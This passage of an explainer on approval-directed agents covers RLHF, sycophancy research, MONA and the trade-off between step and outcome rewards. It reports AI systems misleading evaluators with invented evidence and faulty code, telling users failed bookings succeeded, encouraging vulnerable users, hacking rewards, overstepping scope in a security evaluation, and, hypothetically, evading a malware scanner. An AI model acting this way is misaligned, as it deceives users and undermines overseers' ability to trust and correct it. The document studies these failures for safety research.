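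Best-of-N sampling comes closer to Arthur's way of choosing. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Ordinary assistants don't consult the reward model when they answer a user. An assistant that has learned to be honest in training may refuse to flatter a user because honesty has become part of its character, without predicting how anyone would rate the response.

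Comparisons can also lose information that Hugh's ratings were supposed to convey about how much better one action is than another. Suppose the assistant advises drivers whether to cross Arthur's bridge, and raters who know whether it will hold prefer the advice to cross in 99% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that advice scores ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, more than the advice to wait, however many people a collapse would kill. Hugh's ratings lose the same information when he gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest.

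Having many raters causes a related problem, because the formula counts only how often they choose each response and not how strongly they feel. If 60% of them slightly prefer a joke and the other 40% find it deeply insulting, the joke gets the higher score. An individual overseer could weigh how strongly people feel.

### Raters who prefer agreement

A model trained on approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of a poem would still discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributed it to her.

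The researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had used for training to see whether raters were encouraging this. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or assertive. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

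The Claude 2 reward model had similarly mixed preferences. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive response that agreed with her above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained her mistake above the response that agreed with her, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored agreement 45% of the time. The reward model therefore judged better when a response included the reasons, as Christiano's informed overseer would.

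Sharma and colleagues then tested what happened when a model was optimized for this reward. Best-of-N sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, and the reduction was larger when the conversation scored by the reward model began with a request for truthful answers. Adding this request is a small version of Christiano's suggestion that programmers can change the overseer by describing a different one. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so raters could not have been the only cause, but their preferences were not strong enough to remove the sycophancy.

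### Approval in three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether preference training makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. The two tasks were answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, with arguments for the answers, and writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten for a program, and earned more when they were right.

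| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after | Rise in acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. When answering questions, they learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. In programming, they learned to write faulty code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

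The experiment on questions also roughly measures the gap between what people approve of quickly and what they would approve of on reflection. The researchers took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Training on something like quick approval increased quick approval but did little to increase considered approval. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and a hypothetical Hugh would have had hours to read the passage, so the results are better evidence about the usual way of collecting approval than about Christiano's ideal.

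### When users are the overseers

Developers can also collect approval from users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on such feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or, sometimes, to try to talk them out of the trip.

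In another task, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would be very hard to detect from an average rating.

Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

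This is good evidence that feedback from a few vulnerable people can shape a model's behaviour towards them, but not that this often happens in practice. The researchers simulated the users and included hints in the user descriptions about who was easily influenced. Two of the four kinds of task also lasted two turns, so the model could gain by influencing a user's later ratings, which it can't do when it gives only one response.

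In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy under control. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had given more weight to the users' quick approval than to the testers' more careful judgement.

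### Asking again after the outcome

A rater might judge better if she could see what a response led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In the standard version, a simulated customer talks to the assistant, decides what to buy and rates the conversation. In the hindsight version, she learns whether the product meets her needs before rating the conversation.

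Suppose she wants a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. They defined true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed a requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

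| Training | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had little reason to choose the better one.

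Christiano let the hypothetical Hugh judge with hindsight, but Farquhar and colleagues warned that basing approval on outcomes can give an agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by generating the outcome with a model that doesn't see the conversation, so a glowing description of the television can't improve its simulated resolution. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, as it is meant to, and her rating reflects whether the purchase was good for her.

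The method suits a single purchase with a few checkable features. If an assistant helped someone choose a career, a simulation would have to cover years of her life and might leave out what she would later regret. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages would need simulations that adapt to the situation.

### How sycophantic current assistants are

Sycophancy persists in language-model assistants. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who never gives up a mistaken belief and answers each of the assistant's arguments with a new one. The table shows how often assistants had given in after 5 and 25 turns, on 100 questions with a false premise and 100 based on a stereotype.

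| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false premises include two to eight questions per model that the assistant got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 turns agreed with 88% of its verdicts. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the differences are already large after five.

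When models with readable reasoning gave in, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the turns analysed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. Their evidence shows that these failures are often not due to ignorance, but the cause could be a habit of ending arguments rather than a desire for approval.

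*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more ordinary conversations, with five user messages and five replies. The eight widely used models it tested tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure. The test is probably harder than everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model had failed. They also found that telling models to put accuracy first could make them cold and dismissive. Someone who has just lost her job may reasonably approve of a kind reply, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing everything users like.

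Other measurements do not agree on whether sycophancy is declining:

- Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.
- *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 17 models reversed their positions on between 5.3% and 55.7% of topics, and that more capable models did so less.
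- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found sycophancy in every model it tested, and no significant trend among models released since 2024.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0.

These studies use different questions and definitions, so their percentages are not comparable. Defending a correct answer may be easier for more capable models, but greater capability has not reliably made them less agreeable.

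### How much comes from preference training

If raters' approval were the main cause, sycophancy should increase sharply during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for such an increase was mostly observational. It was often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both were responsible.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of sycophancy to three families of open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

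*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two kinds of deference. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Models with only pretraining already gave weight to such claims, and gave more to a professor's than to those of someone who was usually wrong. In the other test, the user simply objected after the model had answered. Models with only pretraining mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training changed its answers more often.

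Deferring to a professor may be reasonable, since her opinion is evidence, but giving in to a bare objection looks more like an attempt to please. Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named another answer, most of the models with further training abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Someone weighing the evidence would be more reluctant to give up an answer she was sure of.

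Together, these results suggest that approval is not the only source of sycophancy. Some of it comes from imitation, because a model that learns from agreeable examples will be agreeable before anyone rates it. Preference training could correct this if raters consistently penalized sycophancy, but in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, they did so only weakly. The two recent studies used small open models, so preference training may matter more in the systems that large companies sell.

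### Training on whole tasks

Besides answering questions, assistants increasingly fix software, search the web and fill in forms, and one task may take hundreds of steps. Developers train them partly on outcomes, for example by running a program's tests and rewarding the agent if they pass. Such training can teach skills that raters could not, but it also changes what the agent learns to do.

Suppose a developer trains the traveller's agent with a reward for every confirmed booking. The airline rejects her card, so the agent finds her employer's card in her browser and pays with that. Because the booking succeeds, training makes every step that led to it more likely, including the use of her employer's card, and nobody has to approve of that step. If she had rated each step, she would have given this one a very low score.

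The agent is now much closer to a goal-directed one, and its reward covers only what the developer thought to check. Developers can add preference training before or after, or have a reward model read the whole record of the task. But a rater who sees only a polished report may miss the step with the card.

Outcome training may also make a model more sycophantic. Two of the three model families in Yang and colleagues' data had a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify. Sycophancy scores rose after this stage in five of six comparisons. The largest increase, from 81.8% to 93.5%, was in a test of OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions. The other four increases were below 5 points. It is unclear why rewarding correct answers would have this effect.

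Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 also sided more with what it believed its grader wanted as such training went on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

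Neither report shows that outcome training caused the behaviour. But an agent that took only steps its overseer would rate highly would not break into another company to learn about its scorer, unless it badly misjudged the overseer. These systems therefore approximate Arthur much less closely when they work alone on long tasks than when they answer a single question.

### Deference and values in developers' plans

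Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their assistants to behave. An AI judge can use such a document to compare responses during training. The document then has the same role as Christiano's description of Hugh, because it specifies whose standards the judge should apply.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies mainly on ranked instructions. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also covers incomplete instructions, since an assistant has to fill in details while limiting its effects on the world. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the ranking is meant to balance usefulness to users and developers against preventing serious harm.

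The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from pursuing goals of its own, such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. OpenAI also describes the section as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An assistant that met this standard would resemble an act-based agent, although it would follow a hierarchy of instructions instead of one person's considered judgement.

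In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that gives the assistant more values of its own. Anthropic asks Claude to care about honesty and about the people its actions affect, and to use judgement where the rules don't cover a case. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown to get its way. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to put this acceptance of human oversight above its other values, and to maintain it independently of them.

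The constitution also discusses an alternative close to approval-direction, in which an AI has no values of its own and cares only about conforming to a person, an institution or a document. Such an AI might refuse to help build a weapon only because its developer forbids it, not because it cares about the victims. Anthropic accepts that this kind of AI might be less likely to undermine human control. Anthropic's main worry is that if the AI ever stopped conforming, it would have no other reason to behave well.

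This is a reasonable objection to Arthur, who has no values of his own to guide him if he misunderstands Hugh or starts to follow someone else. But an assistant's own values can also give it a reason to resist correction, especially if training has instilled them slightly wrongly. Anthropic's approach therefore depends on Claude continuing to accept oversight when its other values conflict with doing so. OpenAI's relies on the people at the top of the hierarchy to give good instructions.

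The two companies also need to distinguish help from flattery. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. A user who asks for code may not want to learn how it works, but one who has said she wants to improve her programming probably does. To meet this standard, Claude has to predict a judgement that the user may never make, as Arthur does with Hugh. A thumbs-up at the end of the conversation would be poor evidence of that judgement.

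## What the design costs in capability

Even if training on approval makes agents safer, it will do little good if nobody uses it. The competitiveness objection is that developers will instead build agents rewarded for results, because these will outcompete agents that take only steps whose purpose their overseer can see. This objection assumes that some of the best strategies look pointless or bad to an overseer, that training on results can find them, and that they are valuable enough to decide which agent people buy.

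Christiano shares much of this worry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody yet knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial, and that competition would by default push developers far towards effectiveness. He guessed that without competition the problem might be about a third as large, but he thought many people would still deploy AI as soon as it was practical because they want to be richer next year.

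His example was an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it, but refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

An approval-directed agent can miss good strategies. Developers also have to pay for the overseer's judgement, and work may stop while she thinks. Hubinger's comparison of alignment proposals treats performance competitiveness (how well the finished system works) separately from training competitiveness (what it takes to produce the system). An approval-directed agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

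### A move that no expert would have recommended

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who came to see it as brilliant only after the game.

Suppose a Go expert had trained AlphaGo by rating each move before seeing what followed. She would have judged Move 37 by what usually happens in positions she knew, and few people had ever seen a strong player win from a move like that. The table gives illustrative figures.

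| Move | Her forecast of AlphaGo's chance of winning | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The usual move | 55% | 55% |
| Move 37 | 48% | 60% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn how often an unusual move really wins by playing many games and counting the wins. MONA gives the move no credit for those later wins, so it teaches the program to play the usual move. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

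In his interview with Lindner, Filan doubted that Move 37 was the best example. He had watched the video of the match, in which Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and the commentators seemed to find it unusual rather than foolish. Filan therefore thought that a top player might have rated the move quite highly, though a good amateur would not.

He thought some openings discovered by Go programs were better examples. A person may see nothing good in the first move of such an opening until the program has answered several of her best replies. Even in these cases, looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see why the move is good, in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves.

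Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a model that plays like a good amateur, to find out how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expected MONA to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still produce a program significantly better than any human.

Go also favours training on results because its rules define winning perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or could exploit a mistake in the scoring, and people can't always tell which. In their coding experiment, the ordinary agents learned to exploit the reward, so they earned more of it than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs.

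### Paying for judgement and waiting for it

A developer can use one set of labelled photographs to train many image classifiers. Approval is harder to reuse, as Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*. When people rate a system's answers, their ratings apply to those answers, and a different system will give different ones. The same system also gives new answers as it learns, so people have to keep rating them.

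Christiano suggested using a learned overseer, asking people only about the most informative cases, and making more use of unrated data. He also saw an advantage in comparing answers instead of scoring them, because developers would have to keep adjusting a scoring scale as the system improved but could keep using the same model of which answer is better.

The amount of human work grows quickly when people rate every step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. At half a minute per rating, that would take about 6,700 hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that collecting such ratings for each task an agent has to learn is impractical, and describes most later research as an attempt to rate steps without people.

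AI judges reduce the burden but don't remove it. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on many kinds of task, reports that computing the judges' scores had become one of the main limits on training speed.

Even an overseer who is cheap to employ may be slow. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* notes that agents may have to wait while someone reviews a potentially catastrophic action, and that training an agent as it works is less effective when ratings arrive late. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps of two seconds each, or about 17 minutes of work. If it has to wait while a person reviews five of those steps for ten minutes each, the job takes about 67 minutes.

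MONA may offset some of these drawbacks. Its calculations are simpler, though Lindner told Filan that collecting approval probably uses more resources than this saves. In some of the team's experiments, MONA agents also explored more efficiently, because they learned good first steps early and then practised from there.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

Process supervision is feedback on individual steps, and outcome supervision is feedback on the final result. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on math word problems in 2022. Lightman and colleagues then found that a reward model trained on ratings of each step did significantly better than one trained only on final answers.

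Results from 2026 also favour adding feedback on steps, including for agents. *AttnSR* (2026) tested this with a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the model performs through text. The model succeeded in 91.2% of new tasks when rewarded only for the final result, and in 97.1% when also rewarded for steps. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) reports that an earlier system, RLAnything, was consistently better at operating graphical interfaces, playing text games and writing code with both kinds of reward than with rewards for results alone.

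These findings don't refute the competitiveness objection, because neither system used approval as MONA does. *AttnSR* identifies the steps that mattered most to the model's final response, then rewards or penalizes them depending on how the task ended. *OpenClaw-RL* has a judge rate each step several times after seeing what happened next, then adds the average rating to the reward for the outcome. Both methods use results to improve the feedback on steps, whereas MONA's overseer is supposed to judge steps without seeing their results. The experiments show that detailed feedback helps agents learn, but they don't measure what an agent loses when it can't learn from results.

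A theorem in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies when this loss can occur. An agent that maximizes expected total step reward is sure to get the best expected final result only if the action leading to that result always has a higher expected total than any worse action. If later step rewards don't count, as in MONA, this condition applies directly to the overseer's ratings. The Go expert violates it when she rates the usual move at 55% and Move 37 at 48%. Her ratings could be badly wrong without doing harm, as long as she rated the best move highest.

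Step ratings may also be less necessary than they seem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that learning from results does not inherently require much more data than learning from steps, provided the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. This finding is theoretical, and such data can be hard to get for a task with hundreds of steps. *The Horizon Gap* explains that as tasks get longer, a single reward at the end provides less information, and noisier information, about each step.

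### What developers reward now

Developers have increasingly turned to rewards that a program can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as preference training with the reward model replaced. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to teach its models to reason. A model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours the ones that score better than the rest of the group, without anyone having to approve the reasoning behind them.

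Other developers train agents in a similar way. The *GLM-5* report (2026), on a large Chinese language model, describes reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 environments with verifiable results, covering software engineering, terminal work and difficult searches. *MintAct* (2026), an agent that operates computers through their screens, is trained with an AI judge that reviews the whole record of a task and decides only whether the agent completed it. *AgentOmnia* combines fixed rules with judges that apply written criteria, including general standards of conduct. This is closer to approval, although the judges score a completed task.

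Leading American developers publish less about their exact mix of rewards, so it is unclear how much they use step ratings. For developers who describe their methods, verifiable results are central to training agents, and preference training remains important for conversation.

One reason to reward results rather than individual steps is that labels for results are relatively easy to collect, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), although they can reward a flawed step that happens to lead to a correct answer. Rewards for results can also be more reliable. According to *VeriGate* (2026), they are hard to hack if the program that checks the results is trustworthy, whereas a learned judge of steps can be biased and exploited. An approval-directed agent that uses a learned overseer has the same weakness.

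Many results are hard to verify. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that this is often what limits the training of research and coding agents, and that reward hacking is the usual failure. For example, if a developer calculates the reward from a summary of what an agent did, the agent may get credit for work it never did.

Training on results may also make step ratings cheaper. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was correct. They rewarded only the prediction about the final answer, but the model also got better at marking steps, because finding an error helps to predict a wrong answer. It performed strongly on a test of this skill after training on only about 3,200 solutions. A learned overseer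 of this kind would learn what a good step is from records of which solutions succeeded, so if those records were wrong, its judgement might be too.

### Whether approval can be cheap

Christiano has said he doesn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by reinforcement learning. He can see why an imitation learner would be, like the robot that copied a person stacking blocks.

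Christiano gave his fullest argument in *ai control on cheap*. The overseer's judgement takes a lot of resources to obtain, but the agent needs it only for training and can act immediately afterwards. Christiano hoped the overhead would be modest and would not grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the agent.

To reduce how much of the overseer's time training takes, he proposed giving the agent an easily measured reward, R, in every trial and consulting the overseer in only a small fraction, ε, of them. When she gives her approval, A, the agent also receives a correction of (A − R)/ε.

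Suppose a travel company earns a commission of 5 when its agent books a certain hotel, but the overseer would rate the booking only 3. If the company consults her in 1% of trials, the agent gets 5 + (3 − 5)/0.01 = −195 in those trials and 5 in the rest. The average is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−195) = 3, which equals her rating.

Rare corrections of −200 would make learning very noisy. Christiano therefore suggested also training a model to predict the overseer's approval and using its prediction in place of the commission. If the model predicted 3.1, the correction would be only −10. He thought the real limit on how rarely developers could consult her was the need to guard against adversarial errors.

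This argument is fairly convincing about the effort of collecting ratings, but it has less bearing on their quality. Christiano's condition for losing no capability is that the expected approval of every action equals its expected true value, whatever evidence the agent has. That requires informed oversight, which the Go expert can't provide.

Christiano's answer was amplification, which lets the overseer put hundreds of queries to assistants as capable as the agent. If the assistants could search as deeply as AlphaGo, they might show her why its Move 37 works. But if they had learned Go only from earlier overseers' approval, they might misjudge the move as she would.

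A critic argued that if the overseer uses ten times as much computation as the agent, the agent may have to devote much of its computation to predicting her. It could then consider fewer actions than an ordinary agent of the same size.

Christiano suspected that society could coordinate well enough to accept aligned AI that cost 10% more than its rivals, or perhaps even twice as much. He still aimed for no extra cost, because he expected many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies to prove completely impractical.

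### Buying back some of the lost performance

An overseer can often recognise a good plan that she could not have made. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to write them, and that he often sees a student's idea and immediately thinks someone should pursue it, even though he would not have had it himself. He therefore expected that an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is, and better still if stronger researchers rated it. This reply works for ideas that are hard to find but easy to appreciate, but it doesn't help with the particle accelerator, where people can't follow the argument even after the AI has given it.

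Developers could also lengthen MONA's horizon, as in the camera experiments. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that adds up rewards over the next M steps, then uses the overseer's approval of the situation the agent has reached. In simplified notation, the agent maximizes

E[rᴵ(now) + γ rᴵ(1 step later) + … + γᴹ rᴵ(M steps later) + rᴬ(the next step)]

Rewards after that point have no direct effect on the score. This differs from lowering the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward 20 steps later still counts for about 12% of its value, but with M set to 10, it counts for nothing.

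In Go, an overseer could then judge an unfamiliar opening ten moves later, when its advantages might be visible. A longer horizon increases the risk of multi-step hacks, and Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the steps within it affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. They think optimizing over a limited horizon is probably less dangerous than optimizing for the whole task.

Besides approval, developers can limit how hard an agent optimizes by using quantilizers, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer aims for a good result rather than the best possible one, because the highest scores are more likely to come from hacking. Filan guessed that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner did not think either method was clearly better, because developers can adjust both to favour safety or performance, and he wanted experiments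 to compare them.

The remaining loss may be worth accepting if failures would be very serious. Suppose a strategy that nobody understands would earn $1 million if it works but do $1 billion of damage if it fails. On average, refusing it is better if the chance of failure is above about 0.1%. If the damage would be only $1 million, refusing is better only if the chance of failure is above 50%. Farquhar and colleagues reason similarly when they reserve MONA for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

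One example of the danger is an agent that developers train to make money by operating a computer. The agent discovers that it can email people ransomware, malicious software that locks their files until they pay. A basic scanner would catch the code. But if the developers also penalize the agent whenever the scanner catches it, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not teach it this, because compressing the code would not seem any more useful to the overseer, even if she had never thought about compression.

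### Where the objection is strongest

The objection is strongest for tasks where success is easy to measure but the reasons for individual steps are hard to explain. Go and drone flying are examples. A developer can easily see whether a drone stays on course but would struggle to say why a particular motor adjustment was right, and the drone can't wait for someone to review each one. The developer could instead reward the results of a short flight and require approval only for where the drone goes and what it does there.

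The objection that this design limits capability is much weaker where results take years to appear or are hard to measure, as with career advice or the choice of a research question. In these cases there are few usable results to train on, so a developer who doesn't use somebody's judgement has to use a substitute such as clicks or sales.

Much valuable work, including software development and running a business, lies between these extremes. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a company made money, but not whether the code is easy to maintain or the company earned the money honestly. An agent trained on approval may therefore do this work better than one that has learned to exploit the checks, but score worse on them. Developers who compare agents by these scores will then choose the one that exploits the checks.
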